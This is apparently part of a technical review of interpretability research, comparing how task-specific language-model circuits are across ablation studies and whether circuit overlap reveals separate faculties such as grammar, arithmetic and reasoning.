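Li and Subramani ran all the ablations in the table. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object (CopyColors), and two sets of multiple-choice science exam questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). The models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B.

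They built each task's circuit by the consensus rule described earlier. If $C_i$ is the top $K$ per cent of nodes for example $i$, the task's circuit contains every node that appears in at least a share $P$ of the $n$ examples' circuits:

$$S_P = \left\{ c : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[c \in C_i] \ge P \right\}$$

The main results use 1,000 examples, $K$ = 10% and $P$ = 50%. Li and Subramani then set every node in the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task A when they ablate B's circuit. The specificity gap for A is the damage from its own circuit minus the average damage from the other five:

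$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A^B$$

If ablating Addition's own circuit lowered its accuracy by 80 points, and ablating the other tasks' circuits lowered it by 50 points on average, its gap would be 30 points. A gap near zero means that ablating the other tasks' circuits does about as much damage, on average, as ablating the task's own.

### Heads and MLP blocks against single neurons

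The table gives the specificity gaps in percentage points, averaged over the six tasks.

| Model | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | MLP neurons, EAP-IG | MLP neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
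| Qwen3 4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Average with mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

When EAP-IG selected whole components, ablating a task's own circuit did hardly more damage than ablating another task's. With relevance patching, this gap averaged 5.4 points, almost entirely because of the two Gemma models. When the methods selected neurons instead, every model had a sizeable gap with both methods, though the gap shrank as circuits grew. With 30% of each example's neurons instead of 10%, the average gaps for the two methods were 18.1 and 14.8 points.

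The component circuits are unspecific largely because they contain the same components. In the Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits for any two tasks had an IoU between 0.62 and 1.00, and those for Boolean Logic and IOI were identical. Judging by the published sizes and proportions, that circuit consists of 21 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and one attention head. It explains little about how the models do either task, because they get every IOI prompt right but score only 57% and 64% on Boolean Logic, where guessing true or false would score about 50%.

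Neuron circuits for different tasks had an IoU of at most 0.19, except for the two ARC tasks, whose circuits had an IoU of 0.35 to 0.56 with each other. Some of this apparent separation arises because a difference in circuit size limits how high the IoU can be. In Gemma 2 2B, the ARC Challenge circuit has about 170 neurons and the CopyColors circuit about 6,900, so their IoU could not exceed 0.025. The ARC Challenge circuit shares an average of 63 neurons with each of the other five circuits, though ARC Easy accounts for much of that average.

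In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own circuit removed 55% to 72% of the model's accuracy on CopyColors and the two ARC tasks, while ablating other tasks' circuits removed 26% to 31%. Differences in circuit size might also have inflated these specificity gaps, since ablating a large circuit should do more damage than ablating a small one. This could explain part of the gap for CopyColors, but not for ARC Challenge, whose circuit is one-fifteenth the average size of the others.

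Alternatively, the neuron circuits may be specific to a kind of answer. Addition requires a number, Boolean Logic "true" or "false", IOI a name, and the other three tasks a letter. Ablating neurons that raise the probability of every number would harm only Addition, even if those neurons had no part in adding. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* has the opposite problem. Both tasks it compares require a yes or no, so we can't tell from its results whether the tasks share a way of combining evidence or only a way of producing the answer. A better test of specificity would compare tasks that differ in method but have the same possible answers.

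### Random sets that are hard to match

A random control shows how much damage comes from removing an arbitrary part of the model. Li and Subramani drew theirs from outside the circuit and tried to match its size and its mix of heads and MLP blocks. No such set exists for EAP-IG's component circuits. The Addition circuit in Llama 3.2 3B contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, leaving none for the control, and the other models have only a few to spare. The random control is therefore much more informative for neurons than for components. The specificity gap doesn't have this problem, because it compares one real circuit with others.

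Ablations of attention heads need controls too. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) chose heads by their attention patterns, ablated them in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token, and compared the damage with that from ablating ten random sets of heads in the same layers. On continuing a sequence in OLMo 1B, ablating the chosen heads lowered accuracy by 81 points, but ablating the random sets lowered it by 57.5 points on average. The chosen heads were in the first layer, where removing almost anything does harm, so the 81-point drop alone is weak evidence that they are specific to the task.

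Xu also found heads that seemed suited to a task but weren't necessary for it. In Pythia 1B, removing five heads that attend to the correct name in IOI raised accuracy by 7 points. In OLMoE, a set of previous-token heads, which attend to the token before the current one, mattered more than any other set he tested on three of the four tasks. One of these was Greater-Than, where removing the heads chosen for the task lowered accuracy by only 5 points. But removing the previous-token heads raised OLMoE's accuracy on IOI by 26 points, so they aren't necessary for every task either.

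### The shared core and the exclusive parts

Li and Subramani next split each pair of component circuits into a shared core and two exclusive parts, and ablated each part separately. They used $P$ = 100%, which keeps only components that appear in every example's circuit. They didn't repeat the test for neurons because the shared core would have contained almost none.

Removing the shared core did the most damage on every task except Addition. Removing the components exclusive to one task usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task. For Boolean Logic, IOI and CopyColors, removing the exclusive components had little effect even on their own task. Li and Subramani suggest that these components are either noise from the attribution method or relevant parts that can't support the task alone.

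Addition is the exception, because ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of the models' accuracy on Addition and only 25% on the other tasks. Addition also has a specific circuit in most models at $K$ = 1%, the strictest cut-off. In the Gemma models, this circuit is mostly in the last few layers, while the top components for other tasks come earlier. So whole components can be specific to a task, but a looser cut-off adds many that aren't. From $K$ = 5% upwards, the gap is close to zero for nearly all of EAP-IG's component circuits.

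Ablating parts one at a time can miss effects that depend on several parts together. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looks for sets of heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble those of people with a particular type of aphasia, a language disorder. It finds one set for a task about the Cinderella story and another for a task about a sandwich. In one model, Llama-2-13B-chat, the sets contained 77 and 90 heads and shared 24, compared with about four expected by chance. In all seven pairs of sets that shared any heads, removing only the shared heads did not produce the intended impairment on either task, and neither did removing only the unshared heads. A researcher who ablated only the shared heads might wrongly conclude that they were irrelevant.

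### Seventeen components in all six circuits

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belong to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. Li and Subramani used 16 prompts per task to examine where these three heads attend from the last position of the prompt.

Head 4.10 directs 76% of its attention to the beginning-of-text marker and only 10% to the body of the prompt. Many models have heads like this, called attention sinks, which seem to attend to the first token when they have nothing to add to the model's computation. Head 15.18 directs 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt. It attends to the digits in Addition (34%), the true and false values in Boolean Logic (47%) and the names in IOI (47%). Head 9.21 splits its attention between the beginning-of-text marker and the prompt, and on the multiple-choice tasks it attends to the answer labels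 more than about 90% of heads do.

This fits Li and Subramani's description of the core as general-purpose machinery, but attention patterns alone can't show what the heads contribute. Head 15.18 might do the same thing in every task, such as retrieving whatever the question is about, or it might carry different information in each. Li and Subramani left the 14 MLP blocks for later work, but they suggest that such blocks store knowledge and convert tokens into a form that later layers can use.

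### Specific circuits are less consistent

Neurons are more specific than whole components, but few of them recur from one example to the next. Li and Subramani measured consistency as the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

As noted earlier, the typical values with EAP-IG are 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks and 3.9% for neurons. If a node must appear in 85% of examples instead of half, the average for heads and blocks falls to 60.8% and the figure for neurons falls to almost zero. A neuron circuit may therefore be specific to a task but omit most of what the model uses on any given example.

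One might have expected sparse autoencoder features to do better. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one property of the input. Li and Subramani tried these features in Gemma 2 2B, using about 16,000 for each of the 26 layers.

| Unit in Gemma 2 2B | Reuse across examples | Specificity gap, as a share of baseline accuracy |
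|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 91% to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits and equally specific, but only slightly more consistent. Most of the improvement came from Addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. A larger set of features did not help. However, the autoencoders missed 6% to 53% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer. The ablations left this part in place, and it could contain features that matter.

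A consensus circuit can miss the mechanism altogether, as it did for IOI. Removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features reduced the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example. The IOI neuron circuit has the same weakness, since ablating it also left accuracy unchanged. Comparing two such circuits may reveal more about the prompts than about how the model solves the tasks.

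*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds mostly task-specific groups of features, but how specific they are varies. Removing features for facts about countries left accuracy on most other tasks at or near 100%, whereas removing those for changing the form of a verb lowered accuracy on every task, to as low as 62%. Removing the features for translating words did little harm to other tasks, but this is weak evidence of specificity because it only slightly harmed translation itself.

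### Objections to the component-level result

Setting nearly all of a model's MLP blocks to zero would probably ruin any task, whatever the blocks do. To address this, Li and Subramani repeated the tests with mean ablation, which fixes each node at its average over the corrupted inputs of the task under test. The gaps in the table barely changed for components and grew for neurons, so unnatural activation values are unlikely to have caused the result. But a model whose MLP blocks all produce fixed outputs can do very little with a prompt, even if those outputs are realistic. The near-zero gap shows that every task fails without these blocks, but not that the blocks do the same thing for each task.

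Swapping in values from each prompt's corrupted partner would disrupt the model less, since it leaves general processing intact. Li and Subramani describe this option but used averages instead. Han and colleagues used it on neurons in models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, whereas Li and Subramani's largest model had 4 billion. They replaced the values of the 0.1% of neurons most important for one task while the model did another. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average if the two tasks belonged to the same broad domain, and by 2.5% if they didn't. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results. The specificity of neurons therefore doesn't seem to depend on the ablation method or to be limited to small models.

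Another objection is that Li and Subramani compared nodes rather than edges. Two tasks can use the same MLP blocks but connect them to different heads, and ablating a block cuts all of its connections, including those that only one task needs. The result leaves open whether edge circuits are task-specific, and the low edge overlap that Hanna and colleagues found suggests they might be. One could test this by corrupting only the edges in task B's circuit while the model does task A. To address the coarseness of components, Li and Subramani looked inside the MLP blocks and found specificity there, but their neuron circuits contain no attention heads or edges.

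High node overlap isn't inevitable either. Hanna and colleagues also built circuits from whole heads and MLP blocks, and most task pairs had a low IoU on average across five models, including Gemma 2 2B. The scoring metric may explain part of the difference. Hanna and colleagues compared the right answer with a wrong one, while Li and Subramani used the log-probability of the right answer alone, which may give credit to components that help with any answer.

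Li and Subramani accept that low specificity might reflect how language models work rather than a failure of circuit discovery. Training may favour reusable parts, such as those for retrieving information from a prompt, and the shared core would then be worth studying in its own right. But they criticise earlier work, including Merullo and colleagues' finding that IOI and Colored Objects share 78% of their heads, for treating shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without ruling out that every task needs them. MLP blocks can't explain the 78%, because those circuits contain only heads, and Merullo and colleagues did test what some of the heads do. It would still have been useful to ablate the shared heads and measure the damage to several unrelated tasks.

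### Reporting overlap with and without the core

A practical approach is to report two overlap figures for each pair of tasks, one for the full circuits and one that excludes the core that unrelated tasks also use. The published circuit sizes for Llama 3.2 3B are enough to estimate both.

The Addition circuit has 57 components and shares about 26 with each of the other five tasks' circuits, which average 59 components. This gives an IoU of roughly 0.29. All six circuits share a core of 17 components. Without the core, Addition and another task share about nine of the 73 components remaining across their two circuits, and the IoU drops to 0.12. Nine is still nearly four times the number that random sets of the same sizes would share. For the two ARC tasks, the IoU is at least 0.76 with the core and at least 0.67 without it. Excluding the core therefore removes more than half of Addition's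 overlap with the other tasks, but much less of the overlap between the two ARC tasks, which are closely related.

This calculation is slightly biased against every pair, because the core consists of components that all six circuits share, so removing it can only take away matches. It would be better to define the core from tasks outside the pair. To compare Addition with IOI, one would find the components common to Boolean Logic, CopyColors and the two ARC tasks, and remove those from both circuits. The outside tasks should be varied. Three of these four are multiple-choice tests, so their common components may include some used only for multiple-choice questions.

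The effect of the correction also depends on the unit. It is large here, but removing the MLP backbone from the edge circuits of Hanna and colleagues hardly changed the median IoU. Papers should therefore state the size of the core and the tasks that define it alongside both figures. If removing the core eliminates most of the overlap, the two tasks may still share a mechanism, but every other task in the comparison may share it too.

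## Comparing many tasks at once: does overlap reveal separate faculties?

With circuits for ten or more tasks, researchers can ask whether a model has separate faculties, such as one for grammar and another for arithmetic. Neuroscientists have evidence for such a division in people. The brain's language network responds to grammar and word meaning, but much less to mathematics or reasoning about other minds. If language models are organised the same way, the circuits for two grammar tasks should overlap more with each other than with the circuit for an arithmetic task.

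Studies seem to disagree about whether circuit overlap reveals separate faculties. One found that overlap doesn't separate grammar from other abilities, while another found that it clearly separates grammar and three kinds of reasoning. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers chose their circuits and tasks.

### Reading a task-by-task matrix

Researchers usually start with a matrix that has one row and one column per task, where each cell gives the overlap between the circuits for two tasks. They put tasks of the same kind next to each other, so that pairs within a group form blocks along the diagonal. They then compare the average overlap inside the blocks with the average outside them.

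These averages can mislead. Suppose a group has five tasks, and so ten pairs. Two of the tasks are nearly identical and have an IoU of 0.60, while the other nine pairs each have an IoU of 0.10. The group's mean is then 0.15, even though most of its tasks have little in common. Large groups also dominate a pooled average, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tasks.

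Averaging over models can also hide differences between them. A pair of tasks with an IoU of 0.40 in one model and 0.04 in four others averages about 0.11, the same as a pair with 0.11 in all five. The first pair may share a mechanism in one model, but the averaged matrix can't show it.

Clustering groups tasks without using their labels. The most common method starts with each task in its own cluster, repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, and draws the merges as a tree. Researchers often measure closeness by comparing whole rows of the matrix, so two tasks are close if they overlap to a similar degree with all the others. This can group tasks merely because their circuits are similar in size. The method also produces a tree from any matrix, even one of random numbers, so a tidy tree is evidence of separate faculties only if its branches match groups the researchers defined beforehand.

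The adjusted Rand index is one measure of how closely two groupings of the same tasks match. It is 1 if the groupings are identical and averages 0 if one of them is random.

Cross-task faithfulness depends on the direction of transfer, so clustering tasks by which circuits solve them can give a different tree from clustering circuits by which tasks they solve.

### Does grammar stand apart from other abilities?

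Hanna and colleagues sorted their tasks into two groups using Kyle Mahowald and colleagues' distinction between formal and functional competence. Formal competence means getting the form of language right, and functional competence means using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation. Mahowald and colleagues proposed that models might do better on functional tasks if they kept the two kinds of competence separate, as the brain seems to.

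The five formal tasks were subject–verb agreement, matching a pronoun to a gendered noun, choosing between "ever" and "never", naming a word's category, and giving the plural or singular of an invented word such as "trult". The five functional tasks were IOI, recalling which object is in which box, naming the colour of a listed object, Greater-Than, and naming a country's capital. The researchers also included the capitals task in reverse. They compared edge circuits that were at least 85% faithful in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

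| Median over pairs of tasks | Both formal | Both functional | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge IoU | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Cross-task faithfulness | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.01 one way, 0.05 the other |

The formal circuits overlapped only slightly more with one another than with the other circuits. If the models had a single language network, formal circuits would overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with functional ones.

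Clustering the tasks by IoU didn't separate formal from functional tasks either. The invented-word, agreement and "ever"/"never" tasks formed a cluster, but it merged next with the functional task Greater-Than. IOI and the two tasks about objects formed another cluster, which merged with the formal task of naming a word's category.

Circuit size may explain part of this tree. The four tasks in the second cluster are the four that Hanna and colleagues name as having large circuits. A large circuit and a small one can't have a high IoU, so large circuits will tend to cluster together whatever their tasks. Repeating the analysis with circuits of equal size would show how much of the pattern remains.

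Most of the edges common to all the circuits belong to the MLP backbone, which runs through all the layers. This doesn't fit a possibility that Hanna and colleagues had considered, that the circuits share only an early stage for processing the words, after which formal and functional tasks diverge. The common edges therefore aren't evidence of a language faculty.

The need to read English explains little of the overlap between functional and formal circuits. Functional circuits could contain formal ones because the model has to read a question before it can reason about it, so the researchers tested two tasks that involve no sentences. One was symbolic arithmetic, such as "25 + 3 =", which they ran only in Llama-3 8B. The other was repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still had an average IoU of 0.09 with the formal circuits.

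Cross-task faithfulness gave a different result. When Hanna and colleagues clustered tasks by which circuits solve them, the five formal tasks formed one cluster, and the two capitals tasks formed another, apart from the remaining functional tasks. If the labels of the 11 tasks were shuffled at random, a given cluster of five would have a 1 in 462 chance of containing exactly the five formal tasks. The researchers don't report such a test, and trying several measures, as they did, makes a chance match more likely, but the grouping is probably not an accident. It also appeared more clearly when they built circuits from whole components or from single coordinates of the components' outputs.

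Formal circuits perform better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, but most perform poorly on both. A typical formal circuit recovered only 11% of the gap between clean and corrupted performance on another formal task, compared with at least 85% on its own task.

Hanna and colleagues argue that cross-task faithfulness is a good measure of similarity because, unlike IoU, it gives more weight to important edges. They acknowledge that it can give a circuit a higher score for leaving out components that work against the right answer.

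The published paper draws a stronger conclusion from this divide than the preprint does. The preprint's abstract says only that shared mechanisms between formal tasks "may exist". In the 2026 abstract in *Computational Linguistics*, Hanna and colleagues say the result suggests a set of formal mechanisms shared across formal tasks, though not every task needs all of them. The preprint's edge medians fit the cautious wording better, while the clustering of whole-component and coordinate circuits gives the stronger wording more support. Both abstracts say that a single formal network remains elusive.

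### Arithmetic in digits and in words

"Functional" covers so many abilities that it isn't surprising that no single functional group was found. Kisako and colleagues narrowed the comparison to language and arithmetic, and varied the symbols separately from the operation. They used EAP-IG on ten tasks in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

Two of the tasks were the same calculation in different notation, "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", with the answer in the same notation as the question. Two others used the same expressions but asked the model to translate one notation into the other without calculating. Overlap was low in general, but it was relatively strong between the two calculation circuits and between the two translation circuits. Calculating and translating the same expression did not have similar circuits, so the circuits evidently depended more on what the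 model had to do with an expression than on how the expression was written.

The linguistic tasks included agreement, pronouns and word categories. Their circuits overlapped little with the arithmetic circuits, and circuits from each group transferred poorly to the other group's tasks. As in the study by Hanna and colleagues, the groups were easier to see in cross-task faithfulness than in IoU.

The researchers also tested whether language and arithmetic share a mechanism for handling nested structure. They asked models which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and which word heads the lowest phrase in a sentence such as "many students study". The circuit for one task could not do the other. This is weak evidence against a shared parser, because a model could do both tasks without parsing. It could look for the multiplication sign in the first and pick the word after "many" in the second.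 Kisako and colleagues suspect that models don't parse arithmetic step by step, since the circuits for calculation and for choosing the first operation didn't transfer well to each other either.

The main experiments also score only the first token of each answer. When the task is to spell out "2 * 1 + 3", the model therefore only has to turn "2" into "two", which is much simpler than spelling out the whole expression.

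To check whether circuit size affected the result, Kisako and colleagues kept the top 2.5% of edges, then the top 5%, then the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness. In Qwen3-8B, language and arithmetic remained largely separate under all three rules, but the translation circuits chosen by the 85% rule did worse on other tasks than the fixed-size ones. They think the fixed-size circuits contained edges that translation didn't need.

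They then measured how similar the circuit groupings were across the five models at the 2.5% cut-off. With two clusters, the adjusted Rand index between pairs of models averaged 0.63 and ranged from 0.29 to 1; with four, it averaged 0.45. The groupings clearly agree more than chance would predict, though three of the five models belong to the Qwen3 family. Because the index compares the groupings only with one another, it can't confirm that dividing the circuits into language and arithmetic is right.

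### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues found the clearest separation, using far more tasks and much smaller circuits. They sorted 46 tasks into language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, four domains that correspond to different networks in the human brain. A physical task might involve judging whether a rubber duck floats, and a social task might involve judging how someone feels after losing a competition.

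They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they scored every MLP neuron at the last position before the answer and kept the top 0.1%, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

| Domain | Tasks | Mean IoU within the domain | Mean IoU with other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 0.142 | 0.031 |
| Language | 8 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 0.127 | 0.047 |
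| Social reasoning | 9 | 0.086 | 0.030 |
| All | 46 | 0.129 | 0.030 |

Overlap within domains was more than four times as high as overlap between them. The difference held in all six models and all four domains, and it was significant (p < 0.0001) in a permutation test that shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times. Clustering recovered the domains well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, although the researchers had set the number of clusters to four.

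Formal reasoning strongly influences the overall average because it has 20 of the 46 tasks but 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs. Some of those pairs are closely related tasks, such as adding two numbers in digits and in words. The other domains show the same pattern, so this imbalance affects the size of the average more than the conclusion.

An IoU of 0.129 also means that two tasks in the same domain share only about 23% of their top neurons. Tasks in different domains share about 6%, but their IoU is still about 60 times the 0.0005 expected for random sets of this size. The domains are distinct in that tasks within them share more neurons, but each task still has mostly its own neurons, and some neurons serve several domains.

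Tasks in the same domain also tend to have similar prompts. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two solved examples. Han and colleagues therefore measured prompt similarity in four ways, from counting shared words to comparing sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent a sentence's meaning. Clustering the tasks by these similarities matched the four domains much less well, with adjusted Rand indices of 0.04 to 0.39. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after the researchers controlled for each kind of similarity. The effect was much smaller when they controlled for sentence embeddings (a coefficient of 0.14) than for the other three measures (0.38 to 0.47), so similar meaning probably accounts for some of the overlap.

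These controls compare prompts, but the neurons come from the position just before the answer, so the overlap could still partly reflect tasks having the same kind of answer, such as a number.

As another control, the researchers ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap between domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. When they excluded the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6. Han and colleagues conclude that the four domains appear only in models that can solve the tasks.

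GPT-2 small's size confounds this comparison. The model has 36,864 MLP neurons, so the top 0.1% is only about 37 per task. IoUs between such small sets are noisy, which would make domains harder to detect even if they existed. A better control would be a larger model that fails the same tasks, such as an early training checkpoint of one of the six.

The result also depends on the cut-off. The table adds the IoU that random sets of each size would have.

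| Neurons kept | Within domains | Between domains | Ratio | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.128 | 0.024 | 5.4 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1% | 0.129 | 0.030 | 4.3 | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.047 | 2.1 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.141 | 0.102 | 1.4 | 0.026 |

As the cut-off loosens, overlap between domains approaches overlap within them. Han and colleagues point out that larger sets overlap more anyway, but this explains only a little of the change. Subtracting the overlap expected by chance from the figures in the last row raises the ratio of within-domain to between-domain overlap only from 1.4 to 1.5. Tasks therefore seem to separate by domain mainly in the few neurons that matter most for each task.

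### Five tasks with the same answer format

Circuits for tasks from different domains may overlap only because the tasks share an answer format. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. People increasingly use language models to grade text, but a model may rate two sentences 3 out of 5 for similarity and then answer "No" when asked whether they are similar. The researchers wanted to find where in the model this inconsistency arises.

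Researchers asked five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters to rate text from 1 to 5 on grammaticality, whether one sentence follows from another, similarity of meaning, the quality of a response, and the sentiment of a review. They scored each edge by its effect on the expected rating and compared the top 200. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two of these tasks shared at least about half of their components, mostly in the middle and late layers.

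The researchers also split a task's data in half and extracted a circuit from each half. In Gemma-3-12B, the two circuits had an edge IoU of 0.22 for reviews and 0.26 for response quality, compared with 0.005 to 0.07 for a random baseline. They report that split-half overlap in this model was at least as high as overlap between tasks, so noise from small samples doesn't explain why the tasks share components. But these low values mean that many of the top 200 edges change with the examples, which makes it hard to tell two tasks apart by their edges.

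In the same model, the circuits for response quality and reviews weren't faithful. Restoring their top 200 edges recovered almost none of the rating difference, while 200 edges were enough in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task. For response quality and reviews, overlap therefore shows which components score highly but not which mechanism produces the rating.

To separate judging from formatting, Feldhus and colleagues gave the models the same examples but changed the answer format, for instance from a rating to yes or no. They call the components common to the circuits for both formats the "Latent Evaluator". Of the 17 attention heads they examined for grammaticality in Gemma-3-12B, three belonged to both circuits, nine only to the rating circuit and five only to the yes-or-no circuit. Changing the answer format replaced most of the heads.

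The components shared by the two formats may not be specific to judging. When the researchers merged the sets for three tasks, the merged set in four of the five models consisted of MLP blocks and at most one attention head. This resembles the MLP backbone that Hanna and colleagues found in every circuit.

Ablation gives mixed evidence. Zeroing the merged set destroyed the models' ability to rate text. In every model except Gemma-3-12B, it usually did less damage to factual knowledge than removing random components of the same number and type. But this comparison is a weak test, because the random components may include blocks the model can't do without. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the set lowered accuracy on clinical knowledge from 78% to 48%. Random removal lowered it to 20%, but a 30-point drop is still large for a supposedly separate system.

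Moving activations between formats is a more direct test. Feldhus and colleagues recorded the shared components' activations on a prompt that called for a top rating and inserted them into a yes-or-no prompt that called for "no". In Qwen2.5-7B, this flipped at least 99% of answers on four of the five tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, it flipped 97% for similarity of meaning but at most 5% for the other four. The researchers think the later, format-specific components usually receive the judgement intact but fail to use it, though they acknowledge that the activations may be specific to the format in those cases. The results support a shared judgement much more strongly in Qwen2.5-7B than in the other models.

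### Why the studies seem to disagree

The four studies used different units, cut-offs and kinds of answer.

| Comparison | Unit | Cut-off | Answers | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal and functional | Edges, components, output coordinates | 85% faithfulness | Differ by task | No division by type |
| Language and arithmetic | Edges | Top 2.5%, top 5% or 85% faithfulness | Words, digits | Low between groups, higher for a few close pairs |
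| Four domains | MLP neurons | Top 0.1% | Often similar within a domain | Clear division |
| Rating tasks | Edges, components | Top 200 edges | Ratings from 1 to 5 | High for all tasks |

The sharpest conflict is over language. Hanna and colleagues found a median IoU of 0.15 between formal tasks, while Han and colleagues found a mean of 0.099 between language tasks. The overlap between language and other tasks differs far more, at 0.11 in the first study and 0.010 in the second. An explanation of the conflict therefore has to account for the extra overlap between unrelated tasks in the first study.

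The unit is an obvious possible explanation, but it can't be a complete one, because Hanna and colleagues also built circuits from single output coordinates and still found no division when they measured overlap by IoU. But those circuits contained much more than 0.1% of the model.

The cut-off may matter more. When Han and colleagues kept 5% of neurons, the IoUs were 0.141 within domains and 0.102 between them, almost the same as the 0.15 and 0.11 in the formal–functional study. The match is partly a coincidence, because the units, models and tasks differ. Still, Han and colleagues' results show that a division that is clear among the top neurons can look slight in larger circuits from the same models.

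Comparing circuits at equal faithfulness may also have hidden some similarity, because their sizes can differ. Among the formal tasks, agreement has the smallest edge circuit and word categories has a large one, so the two can't have a high IoU. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the same number of neurons for every task. They also kept only neurons that support the right answer, whereas the edge studies ranked edges by absolute score and so included parts that work against the right answer. If some of those parts are active on every task, leaving them out would lower the overlap between domains.

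The rating study suggests that answer format matters a great deal, because most of the heads changed when the format did. But Kisako and colleagues found relatively high overlap between calculations answered in digits and those answered in words. Format may matter less when the two answers have the same meaning, as "5" and "five" do, than when the model must turn one judgement into a rating or a "no".

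The choice of tasks also affects the averages. Five of the eight language tasks in the 46-task study depend on whether a word is singular or plural, compared with two of the five in the formal–functional study. That probably raises the overlap within language. The functional tasks of Hanna and colleagues include recalling capitals and keeping track of objects, neither of which has its own domain in the later study. Han and colleagues also analysed only examples that a model got right, while Hanna and colleagues included some tasks that a model often failed, such as recalling the contents of boxes, on which OLMo's accuracy was 42%.

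### One experiment on common models and tasks

A single experiment could test several of these explanations. Llama-3.1-8B would be a sensible first model, since two of the four studies used it and it is small enough to find edge circuits in. The tasks could include the four shared by the formal–functional and 46-task studies (agreement, "ever" and similar words, word categories and invented plurals) and several from each kind of reasoning. Each task would need two answer formats, such as giving the answer itself and choosing between the letters A and B. The researchers would keep only tasks that the model does well in both formats.

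They would then score edges and MLP neurons on the same examples, build circuits at a range of sizes as well as at 85% faithfulness, and repeat the extraction on split halves. This would settle three matters for that model:

1. **Unit or cut-off.** If edges separate the domains as clearly as neurons do once the circuits are small enough, the cut-off explains most of the conflict. If edges fail to separate them at any size while neurons succeed, the unit does.
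2. **Domain or answer format.** One would compare pairs from the same domain in different formats with pairs from different domains in the same format. Higher overlap in the first set would favour faculties, and higher overlap in the second would mean that answer format matters more.
3. **Overlap or transfer.** Running all the circuits at equal size on one another's tasks would show whether formal tasks still form a group by cross-task faithfulness but not by IoU. If the difference disappears, unequal circuit sizes probably caused it.

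Repeating the experiment in a larger model, such as Qwen2.5-32B, which Han and colleagues used, would show whether the division becomes clearer with scale. Finding edge circuits would take a lot of compute at that size, but the neuron comparison alone would be informative.

No experiment of this kind can decide which tasks belong to which faculty. Both studies that distinguished grammar from reasoning classed naming a word's category as a language task, yet in one of them its circuit overlapped most with circuits for keeping track of a situation. Han and colleagues say that many of their 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so some of their domain labels are informed guesses about which brain network a person would use. Scanning people as they do the same tasks would replace those guesses with data. Researchers could also ask people who haven't seen the matrix to write new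 tasks for each domain, and check whether the circuits for those tasks fall into the expected groups.
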